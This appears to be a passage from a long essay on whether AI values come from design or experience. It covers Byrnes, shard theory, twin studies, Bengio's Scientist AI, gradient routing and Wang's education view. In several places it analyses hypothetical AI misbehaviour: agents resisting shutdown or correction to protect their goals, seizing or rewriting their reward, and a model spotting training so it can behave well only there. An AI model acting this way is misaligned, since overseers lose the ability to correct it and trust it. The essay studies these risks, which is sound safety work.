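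*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, praises Byrnes's synthesis. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain to train different parts of the cortex. But the premise that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its supporters, and expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to reject it.

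### What a designer could fix

Byrnes thinks the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, where programmers can put whatever they want. He also thinks all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's version of this function. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

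Programmers would also choose the system's early training environment, but Byrnes expects that to matter much less in the end, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. He compares it to a child who leaves home and, after years in a distant city, adopts the behaviour and beliefs that fit life there. As a starting point, he suggests mostly ignoring the early environment and assuming that the AGI's eventual behaviour depends on its reward function and the real world.

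Byrnes combines the design and learning views in an unusual way. He expects experience to supply almost all of the content, but the reward function to determine which lessons last. His position implies that two agents with the same reward function and different childhoods would become more alike after a long time in the same world. Nobody can test this on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. Byrnes also warns against applying his conclusions to language models, which he regards as a profoundly different kind of algorithm because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing.

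Byrnes says no one knows what code to put in the reward slot. He wants researchers to develop a field of reward function design, because reinforcement learning specialists have put much more work into maximising rewards than into deciding what the rewards should be. One of his own ideas is to adapt two human drives. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they feel bad. Approval reward makes other people's approval pleasant, and Byrnes thinks it also underlies pride in being honest and respect for social norms.

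A powerful AI with only a sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. An approval reward should work against this, but Byrnes has wavered on whether it would survive in an AI too powerful for anyone to catch misbehaving. The AI would also need a way to tell whose feelings count. If its innate detectors missed some people, it might care about them no more than most of us care about bacteria. If the detectors responded to teddy bears, it might look after teddy bears with resources that could have helped people.

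Developers might instead wait until the right concept has formed, find it inside the trained system, and attach a goal to it. Byrnes supports research into reading trained networks, but doubts that it can solve the problem alone. Some learned content may be very hard to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. There would be millions of entries to examine, and the AGI would keep changing them as it learned. Developers who repeatedly paused their system to check it might lose to a less careful competitor. Byrnes's predictors also have to keep up with changes in the concepts they read, or they gradually become less accurate.

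Developers today usually fix a bad reward function by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the shutdown and prepare for it.

### Shard theory

In September 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, published shard theory, a theory of human values that relies on the inaccessibility argument. It assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out locally random, that the brain learns to predict its inputs, and that it learns from reinforcement. In this theory, values then form as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts.

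Suppose a small child drinks some juice and the sugar triggers an innate reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice. After enough repetitions the child has a juice shard, which becomes active when juice is nearby and favours plans that end in drinking it. An adult has many shards, which may favour different plans at the same time. Pope and Turner think genes supply only crude reward circuits, and that values grow from these through learning.

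Byrnes thinks the reward circuits are more intricate than "crude" suggests, but he agrees that they are much simpler than the desires they lead to. He guesses that describing the circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. A person who likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani doesn't need a gene for each. Genes that affect taste may help explain why the person likes the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would probably add to the river's appeal.

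The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory is a relatively "blank slate" account of human values. He thought the inaccessibility argument misunderstood evolution. Genes build hearts and spines without scanning finished ones, so he saw no reason they should have to scan a brain to influence its values. Pope replied that the theory concerns the mechanisms available to genes, and that it is hard to connect a fixed circuit to a concept learned later. The comparison with organs doesn't remove this difficulty, because the body plan determines where a heart grows, while the location of a concept in the brain depends partly on the person's experience.

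### The evidence from twins

Miller's stronger objection comes from behaviour genetics, which studies how genetic differences between people relate to differences in their traits. Many of its results come from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers can estimate its heritability with a simple formula:

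heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

With correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, heritability is 0.4. The formula assumes, among other things, that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments. Miller cites these results:

| What researchers measured | Heritability | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human traits of all kinds, mostly behavioural | 0.49 on average | 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, with over 14 million twin pairs |
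| Political values | About 0.40 | 2021 review |
| The "Big Five" personality traits | About 0.40 | 2015 meta-analysis of 134 studies |
| Behaviour in other animals | 0.24 on average | 2019 meta-analysis of 476 estimates |

He also cites studies that found religious belief, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty to be partly heritable. In many of these studies, growing up in the same family explained surprisingly little of the variation.

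Heritability often rises with age, too. One review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Byrnes replied that he would expect a rise. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarianism, but who grows up without hearing any arguments for it. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, comes across the arguments, and finds them appealing. Genetic differences can therefore have more effect once people are free to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. Innate rewards also change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty.

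### What heritability measures

Heritability of 0.4 for political values doesn't mean that genes supply 40% of a person's politics. The usual definition is a ratio for a whole population:

heritability = variance associated with genetic differences ÷ total variance

Variance measures how widely people differ. Suppose the variance in some value is 10, of which 4 is associated with genetic differences and 6 with everything else, so heritability is 0.4. If upbringing then becomes more uniform and the 6 falls to 2, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed.

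A trait can be innate and still have a heritability of zero. If everyone were born with the same aversion to pain, and only experience made some people more averse than others, none of the variance would be associated with genetic differences. Heritability estimates can also miss the effect of culture. Researchers usually compare twins within one culture, so a belief that everyone in that culture learns shifts the average without adding to the differences. Miller himself notes that behaviour genetics explains variation and doesn't explain how a trait develops. Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes* that heritability is only a correlative value, and that it isn't even the share of variance that genes explain.

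Turner responds to the twin evidence by arguing that genes can influence values without encoding them. Mathematical ability seems heritable, but he doubts that genes hard-code it, since our ancestors had little need for mathematics. Genes could instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. Designers of artificial networks control something similar when they choose how widely to spread the random starting weights. Cannell suggests that people may also differ in how strong their innate curiosity is and in when different parts of their brains become less flexible.

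This reply reconciles the inaccessibility argument with the twin studies, but it also implies that the starting point isn't neutral. If genetic differences in learning settings make some people more likely to become conservative or religious, the initial design affects their values, even if it contains no concept of conservatism or religion. Pope accepts this. His rough prior was that genes explain about half the variance in a given trait, including values, and he said shard theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

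Identical twins are also evidence against the claim that design determines values. They have almost the same genome and often grow up in the same home, but their political views don't match perfectly. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, and chance events in the womb keep their brains from starting out exactly alike. Still, a heritability of 0.4 is low enough that people with the same genetic "design" can easily end up with different values.

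The same kind of study would be misleading for AI systems if they all had the same design. Suppose a company trains a thousand copies of one architecture on different data. The architecture can't account for any differences between them, because it doesn't vary, but it may still account for something they all have in common.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

A more direct way to look for innate values is to study babies, who have had little time to learn. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. The researchers then offered the babies both characters. Of the 16 ten-month-olds, 14 reached for the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds. Many people took this as evidence that babies have some moral preference before their parents could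 have taught it.

ManyBabies, an international network of infant researchers, later repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. Its 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 of them met the conditions for the analysis. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49.34% of the babies chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object with no face, and 55.85% of the babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

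The replication is much stronger evidence than the original study of 28 babies, so the hill experiment is no longer good reason to think that babies have an innate preference for those who help others. Humans may still have innate social preferences that are too weak for this experiment to detect or that appear later, as sexual desire does.

### Copying how people acquire values

Even without ready-made values, people might have innate machinery that leads them to acquire certain values as they grow up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes people as starting life with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to painful stimuli, and dispositions to form new preferences in response to experience. On this account, most of the information in an adult's values comes from experience rather than the genome. Bostrom considered building similar machinery into an AI, an approach he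 called associative value accretion.

Bostrom's example is love for another person. Genes don't contain the concepts of a person or well-being, but they help build a brain that will develop those concepts in a normal human environment. The brain will also develop the concept of a flowerpot, so something innate must make people form values about other people rather than flowerpots. Bostrom noted that scientists didn't understand this mechanism well. Cannell's proxies and Byrnes's trained predictors are attempts to explain it.

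Bostrom doubted that designers could copy the human mechanism. Evolution took a very long time to produce it, and it probably fits the human brain too closely to work in a machine built differently. It would work in a detailed digital copy of a brain, but anyone able to make one could instead copy an adult's brain, with values already formed. Designers could invent a different mechanism for an AI, but a small difference in the AI's dispositions might lead it to form quite different values from the same experience.

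Turner is more hopeful, because he expects that genes guide the growth of values indirectly and that developers will be able to guide an AI with similar methods. Byrnes wants to copy only some human drives, since few people would want an AI with teenage angst, bloodlust or a craving for status. He also warns that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI, because they have so far operated only in human bodies, in people who grow up in human cultures at human speed.

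## Designs that leave goals out or give them a fixed place

Byrnes would give an AI a few of the better human drives, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would prefer to give the most capable part of an AI system none. Designers can also use structure only to control which of a network's weights hold its goals, and let the network learn those goals from data.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without trying to change it. They think the two usual ways of training AI both tend to produce goals that nobody chose. A language model learns to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to protect itself and, if it can, to take over the mechanism that delivers its reward.

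"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI could escape human control only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness together. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not, but it would acquire a preference if its designers gave one category twice the weight of another. The proposed Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have no goals, and it can only output probabilities.

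It has two parts. The world model proposes theories about what causes what, written in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine, which Bengio's later work calls the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer. In principle, it should weigh up every theory:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of weight × P(answer | question, theory)

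The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights add up to 1. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to get the same weight.

Suppose the household robot plans to carry a pan of hot water past a child, and two theories explain the data equally well. One puts the chance of a scald at 20% and the other at 0%. With equal weight on each, the correct estimate is 10%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory and ignore the other, so the robot could be confident that there was no danger.

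Nobody can add up all possible theories, so the network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and his co-authors note that researchers have so far tried the methods they have in mind only on specialised theories that a fairly small network can generate.

The Predictor also has to learn what is true rather than what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program rewrite every source before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said it. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The Predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true. Likewise, it would treat a novel in which a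 robot begs for its life as evidence about novelists, not as a text to continue.

An ordinary program called a scaffold surrounds the Predictor and controls how its answers are used. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability of some specified harm, and block the answer or action if that probability is too high. Designers can write this query in words, so they don't need to know in advance where the network will store its concept of a person. But they have to trust that the network interprets the words as they do, and the 2026 paper relies on untested assumptions about this.

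### Why its designers expect no goals

The 2025 paper's main argument concerns the training objective. A reinforcement learning agent can get more reward by changing the world, but the Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, so it can reduce its loss only by changing its own weights. Each consistent question also has a single correct probability, given the data and the initial probabilities assigned to the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it hard to carry out a long plan.

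Bengio and his co-authors also considered whether the world model might adopt a theory with a hidden agenda. Such a theory would need extra bits to describe the agenda, which would sharply lower its prior weight. Any computing power used for plotting would also be unavailable for prediction.

These arguments are strongest for a perfectly trained system, which real training never produces. A preference for short theories also doesn't guarantee that the network approximating them will be free of goals. The 2026 paper tries to deal with imperfect networks.

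It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning developers must never select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use it. For instance, they couldn't release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out better. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the consequences of publishing its own forecasts. What happens after release can enter the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary observation.

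In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, so any pull towards +5 requires an equal pull towards −5. It therefore can't push the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and the authors acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process to have the symmetry, since an imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors.

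### The safety bound

The central result of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns how often training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers first name a harm, such as the AI escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with the scaffold's safety check in place, raises the odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. The bound is:

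P(Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with about the same loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the groups. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would produce a dangerous Predictor.

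The proof is a few lines long, and it is useful only if C × R is small. The authors argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

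They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real figure could be much larger because one flaw can cause many mistakes. A Predictor that models emotional dependence poorly might misjudge thousands of conversations in the same way.

C is supposed to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm. But dangerous networks could still share some feature that training favours for other reasons. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous networks with about the same loss, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

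This claim is about likelihood, and it depends on much more than architecture. The objective has to ignore consequences, the data have to separate facts from what people say, and the starting weights have to make dangerous networks rare. The full design therefore does not start from a pretrained language model, which might already have picked up human drives.

### What LawZero has tested

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, announced the safety argument in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI and leaves empirical tests to future work. It lists what the program that rewrites sources must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

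In one of its experiments on existing language models, LawZero found that models can recognise two kinds of interference with their internal activity: dropout, which developers have used during training to randomly switch off parts of a network, and random noise, which they sometimes add when a model is in use. LawZero's summary raises the possibility that a model could use such a difference to tell whether it is in training, whatever text it is reading. A model with goals of its own could then behave well only during training. The result is a reason to want a system without such goals, but it isn't evidence that the Scientist AI would be one.

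In the short term, Bengio and his co-authors plan to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risks of proposed actions. This would be quicker than training one from scratch, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from imitating people. Testing it would therefore provide little evidence about whether training from scratch produces a model without goals.

### Could goals emerge anyway?

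Good prediction might itself become a goal. The 2025 paper concedes that an AI trying to maximise its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable. But it argues that the Scientist AI is not rewarded for future accuracy, because its loss is calculated only on a fixed set of data.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold chooses between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower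 risk of harm.

Training might also produce a network with an internal process that pursues its own goal, which is harder to rule out. The authors answer that such a process would either show up in the system's explanations of its predictions or have to produce a consistent pattern of false safety judgements, which they expect to be very rare. They admit that some of what a network represents may never appear in words.

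The second half of their answer seems weaker than the chatbot calculation suggests, because a single hidden goal would automatically produce a pattern that ten thousand separate accidents would be very unlikely to produce. How much this weakens the answer depends on how often training produces such a goal, which in turn depends on the unknown values of C and R.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

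Even if the Predictor has no goals, a user can easily build an agent around it. A simple program could:

1. ask the Predictor which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal;
2. carry out that action;
3. add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

The resulting system pursues a goal that is written in the program rather than stored in the Predictor's weights. It also has the memory that the Predictor lacks, because each new question contains the history so far. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of loop in their 2025 paper and say that a user might create one deliberately or by accident.

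The paper's main technical defence is to have another copy of the Scientist AI check each question, answer or action. This copy considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Someone who controls the whole system can remove this check, so the paper also calls for security measures, laws and international treaties.

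In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. The later safety argument leaves such agents for future work. *AI Safety* (2026) places the Predictor within a wider set of protections. For example, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor can forecast its likely effects, but the system still needs independent verification and controls on its operation.

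### Competition from agents

Companies may prefer agents because agents can run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. The 2026 paper argues that a scaffold can do most of this. It can search databases or run simulations and give the results to the Predictor, as long as nobody trains the Predictor on the effects of its answers. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors also explained how the Scientist AI could help design experiments by looking for the one expected to most reduce uncertainty between competing theories, which people would then carry out.

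This shows that a system without a goal-seeking core could do useful research, but not that it would match an agent trained directly on success at a task. The training rules forbid feedback on task success, and if such feedback makes systems much better, developers will be tempted to use it. The 2025 paper accepts that competition is already pushing companies and countries towards more autonomous AI, and argues that safer ways to get the same benefits would make regulation easier to agree on.

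### LeCun's opposite conclusion

LeCun disagrees with Bengio, and calls his own recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's" in a statement reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). As in his reply to Hinton, he wants AI systems to pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails, and to be unable to do anything else.

LeCun (2024) also linked intelligent behaviour to objectives in slides for a Harvard lecture. He did the same in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk of AI to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

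Bengio and LeCun differ on how precisely people can state what they want. Bengio and his co-authors think that a strong optimiser will exploit any gap between a stated goal and the intended one, and they doubt that anyone can formally define right and wrong. Their safety check is supposed to keep open every plausible reading of a rule and block any action that would be harmful under even one of them. LeCun's objective-driven AI assigns each predicted state a definite cost, and the agent searches for the plan with the lowest cost.

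Searching for the most efficient plan can make rare errors much more important. Suppose a learned model mistakes 1 in 1,000 dangerous plans for safe ones. A planner that considers 10,000 dangerous shortcuts will find about 10 that the model classifies as safe, and it may well choose one because it is more efficient than the safe route. A system that only answers questions doesn't search for such plans.

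But Bengio's design loses some of this advantage when it guards an agent, because the agent may search for plans that pass the check. The 2025 paper says the guard must be at least as capable as the agent. The guard would also refuse requests based on contradictory or extremely unlikely assumptions, where its probabilities are least reliable.

So the designs are less opposed than LeCun's statement suggests. Both use a learned model to predict consequences and a fixed procedure to rule out bad ones. In LeCun's design that procedure also drives the search for actions, while Bengio wants the part that predicts consequences to have no goals concerning them.

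### Choosing where a network learns something

Gradient routing doesn't require designers to write a goal or keep one out. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues control which parts of a network can learn from which examples. They add a multiplier, called a mask, to the calculation that works backwards from the loss to find each weight's slope. In the simplest case:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × mask × slope)

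A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the example as usual, and a mask of 0 prevents any change. Suppose the household robot's network has two modules, A and B. Its designers want A to learn from examples of handling people and B to learn from examples of handling objects. Take one weight from each module, both starting at 0.50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 2:

| Training example | Mask for A | Mask for B | New weight in A | New weight in B |
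| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any example, without routing | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Handling a person | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Handling an object | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The mask affects only learning. Blocking a slope doesn't change the values that pass forward through the network, so both modules can still contribute to the robot's output on every example. Cloud and colleagues place the masks on connections within the calculation, so a 0 can also stop learning in earlier weights that the slope would have reached through that connection. Masks can have values other than 0 and 1, and designers don't have to specify one for every example or connection.

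Cloud and colleagues also applied the method to reinforcement learning, where separate modules learned separate behaviours. If the robot were trained this way, its designers could switch off module A and see whether the robot stopped being gentle. If it did, they would have some evidence that the gentleness was in module A.

This partly answers Turner's objection that nobody knows before training which circuits will hold a concept. Designers can choose a region in advance and direct the relevant examples to it. They still won't know how the region encodes what it learns, so they can't write a fixed goal that reads the concept of a person from it. They can, however, switch off or remove the region without knowing the encoding.

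The separation depends on accurate labels. If some examples of handling people are mislabeled, module B may learn a little gentleness too, and switching off A won't remove all of it. Routing may also make the robot less capable. For example, both modules need to know how hard to grip, and with strict masks each has to learn this from only some of the examples. Designers could add a third module that learns from every example, but it might then learn part of the gentleness.

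If the Scientist AI works, its design would ensure that the Predictor has no goal, whatever data it is trained on, as long as the data meet the design's requirements. Gradient routing fixes only where a goal is stored, so if trainers reward the robot for being rough with people, the same masks will direct the roughness to module A.

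## The argument that values come from experience, and the experiments on training data

If the trainers' rewards determine whether module A holds gentleness or roughness, the robot's design settles very little about its values. Pei Wang, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Temple University, thinks this would be true of any intelligent machine. He defended the view in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an April 2012 debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety.

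### Wang's case for education

Wang's argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources.
2. An adaptive system derives new goals from the goals it already has and from its beliefs, and its beliefs depend on its experience.
3. The new goals need not follow logically from the first ones, and they may conflict with each other.
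4. So the goals a system acts on change with its experience, and anyone who wants to control the goals has to control the experience.

He concluded that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He thought designing a safe AI was as hopeless as requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) attributes to limited resources. A system can't consider all its goals in every decision, and it can't keep a complete record of how it derived each one. Suppose the household robot starts with the goal of keeping people safe. It learns that most burns happen in the kitchen, so it adopts the goal of keeping the children out. Ten years later the children can cook, and keeping them out no longer serves the original goal. But the robot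 has lost the record of why it adopted the second goal, so it still blocks the door.

Wang conceded that initial goals matter, though he thought it wrong to assume that they will always dominate. He also conceded that education guarantees nothing, because teachers can't control everything a system experiences, and a well-meaning system can still do damage in a situation it doesn't understand. He accepted that an AGI would probably form goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. People have dangerous goals too, and he thought the remedy in both cases was to keep such goals from becoming dominant. One reader of the dialogue objected that people are bad at educating even children, who share our drives and physical limits. If Wang is right that an AI's values come from its experience, our poor record as educators may be a reason not to build an AGI.

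Wang called a system's design "morally neutral". He meant that designers can give the system any initial goals, and that two systems with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals if their experiences differ. The second point contradicts the view that design determines values. In 2012 he could support it only by argument and by comparison with people, but experiments can test it.

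### Would a capable agent protect its goals?

Muehlhauser agreed that experience would change an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else, but he thought this would not be true of its final goals. Following Bostrom, he argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent any change to them. Yudkowsky's AI, which blocks the deletion of its third supergoal, acts on this reasoning.

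Muehlhauser's reply assumes an agent that has a distinct set of final goals, compares possible futures by those goals, and can foresee a change to them and stop it. Wang doubts most of this. In his account, the initial goals are one influence among many, and a system with limited knowledge can't reliably predict the consequences of its actions. The robot at the kitchen door's goals changed while it was learning about burns, without it ever deciding to change them. So the reply largely assumes the kind of agent whose existence is in dispute.

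A weaker version of the reply still holds, because an agent can have a reason to keep its current goals even if they aren't permanent. If a year of good teaching has made the robot care about people, that concern gives it a reason to avoid experiences that would make it care less. This version doesn't favour the design view, because the agent may have learned the goals it protects. It does suggest that teachers have a limited time to educate a capable system before it may resist their corrections. This complicates Wang's expectation that people would learn how to educate AGI mostly by practising on young systems.

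Whether an agent protects its goals also depends on how it chooses actions. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, compare two kinds of agent. Simplified, their rules are:

goal maximiser: choose the action with the highest U(predicted world)

reinforcement learner: choose the action with the highest r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

U is the agent's current standard for judging a world. Each r is a reward the agent expects to receive later from whatever reward system it has by then, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

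Suppose the robot earns 10 units of reward for each useful day, and finds a way to rewrite its reward system so that it earns 100 a day for doing nothing. A goal maximiser predicts that the household would get no help, rates that outcome poorly by its present goals, and leaves the reward system alone. A reinforcement learner expects ten times as much reward and makes the change. Herd and his co-authors have some doubts about whether the goal maximiser would be as safe in practice as in theory. But if they are roughly right about the reinforcement learner, a system can be very capable and have no reason to protect its present goals.

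### Each remedy makes something else worse

Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a system's effective goals can change.

| Kind of change | Example | Remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation drift: the system comes to value new things | People learn to want money because it leads to other rewards | Hard-wire the goals | The goals now depend entirely on the designers' definitions, which new concepts can upset |
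| Representation drift: the system's concepts change, so an old goal applies to different things | Someone decides that cows count as pets | Let value spread to associated concepts, as it does in people | Motivation drift returns, and both kinds of hacking become harder to prevent |
| Motivation hacking: the system deliberately makes its goals easier to satisfy | The robot that pays itself for doing nothing | Predict the result of every action and judge it by fixed goals | This takes far more computation, and it needs hard-wired goals |
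| Representation hacking: the system arranges to perceive success | An agent that values rabbits simulates them and stops caring for real ones | Also define the goals so that no simulation can satisfy them | The goals become even harder to define |

LeCun's immutable cost is the remedy in the first row, so it has that row's drawback. The cost function stays fixed, but the robot's concept of a person, which the guardrail relies on, keeps changing.

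The second row is more surprising, because it treats drift in motivation as a protection. Herd and his co-authors describe a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping the poor began as a means of following God's word, and through long association it became valuable in itself. A system that valued only its original goal would have stopped helping the poor when it lost the belief. Wang's robot at the kitchen door also kept a derived goal, with a worse result. Whether this kind of drift is good or bad seems to depend on the goals.

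The chapter is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiments. Its dilemma applies mainly to systems that keep learning after their designers have finished with them.

### From education to training data

Wang's position still has supporters. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that the values of any AGI would emerge from its interaction with a complex environment and could change as it learned. Minai says an AGI might gradually lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour or deliberately discard them. He thinks people should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

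Unlike the systems Wang and Minai have in mind, today's language models usually have fixed weights while people use them, so most of the experience that could shape their values is in their training data. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that people couldn't program their values into a machine. A shopper, for example, may care about price, safety, looks and sustainability, but can't list every consideration or give each an exact weight, and is unaware of some of them. He argues that language models instead absorb such values implicitly, along with knowledge, from the text people have written. That text also includes cruelty, fraud and many stories about robots that kill people, and his argument doesn't explain which of these values a model will pick up.

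In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) say that patterns in the data affect how the loss changes as the weights change, which guides training towards certain internal structures, such as circuits for particular tasks. Those structures then determine what the model does in new situations. They argue that most current methods for giving models good values, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the effective data and so change the internal structure only indirectly.

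The middle of the chain is the least understood part. A learner's inductive bias may favour a simple but wrong solution even when the data single out the right one, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't claim that a developer can predict a model's values by reading its data. They compare the present to the early days of steam power, when engineers built working engines without a theory of heat and had accidents as they raised the pressure.

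### Spizzirri's objection

Choosing data in order to produce chosen values is still a way of specifying values. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no such method can be enough by itself, whether developers write the values down as principles or have a model learn them from people's choices. He combines three problems from philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what anyone ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, and the record looks the same.
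- Values such as liberty and mercy may have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them all without distortion.
- AI systems change the world in ways that change what value words mean. An assistant may learn to ask for consent, and then become so close to its user that the user agrees to everything. It still gets explicit approval, but approval no longer protects the user's independence.

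He argues that solving any one of these problems requires solving the others. For example, an AI can learn values from choices only if the choices converge on something, and plural values may never converge.

Spizzirri would replace specified values with a developmental process, in which a system acquires values by interacting with others, as children do. This resembles Wang's view, but Spizzirri would reject much of what is now called teaching an AI. He counts feedback from human raters as specification, because it trains the system towards a fixed record of preferences. He also admits that developers would still have to specify the architecture, the training environment, the aims of development and the criteria for success.

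The proposal doesn't clearly escape his own objections. Other people's reactions, which would guide the system's development, are also only facts about what people do. He also says that any system must settle conflicts between values when it acts, which is true however the system acquired them. His better argument is the practical one that researchers can watch, measure and correct a developmental process, whereas he thinks the gap between a formal specification and human values can never close. The paper is a diagnosis and leaves experiments to later work.

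### Changing one per cent of the pretraining data

A direct test of the learning view is to train models of the same design on different text and compare the results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using language models with 6.9 billion weights, to find out whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents.

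They compared four versions:

- An unfiltered version learned from the ordinary text.
- For a filtered version, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the main data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text.
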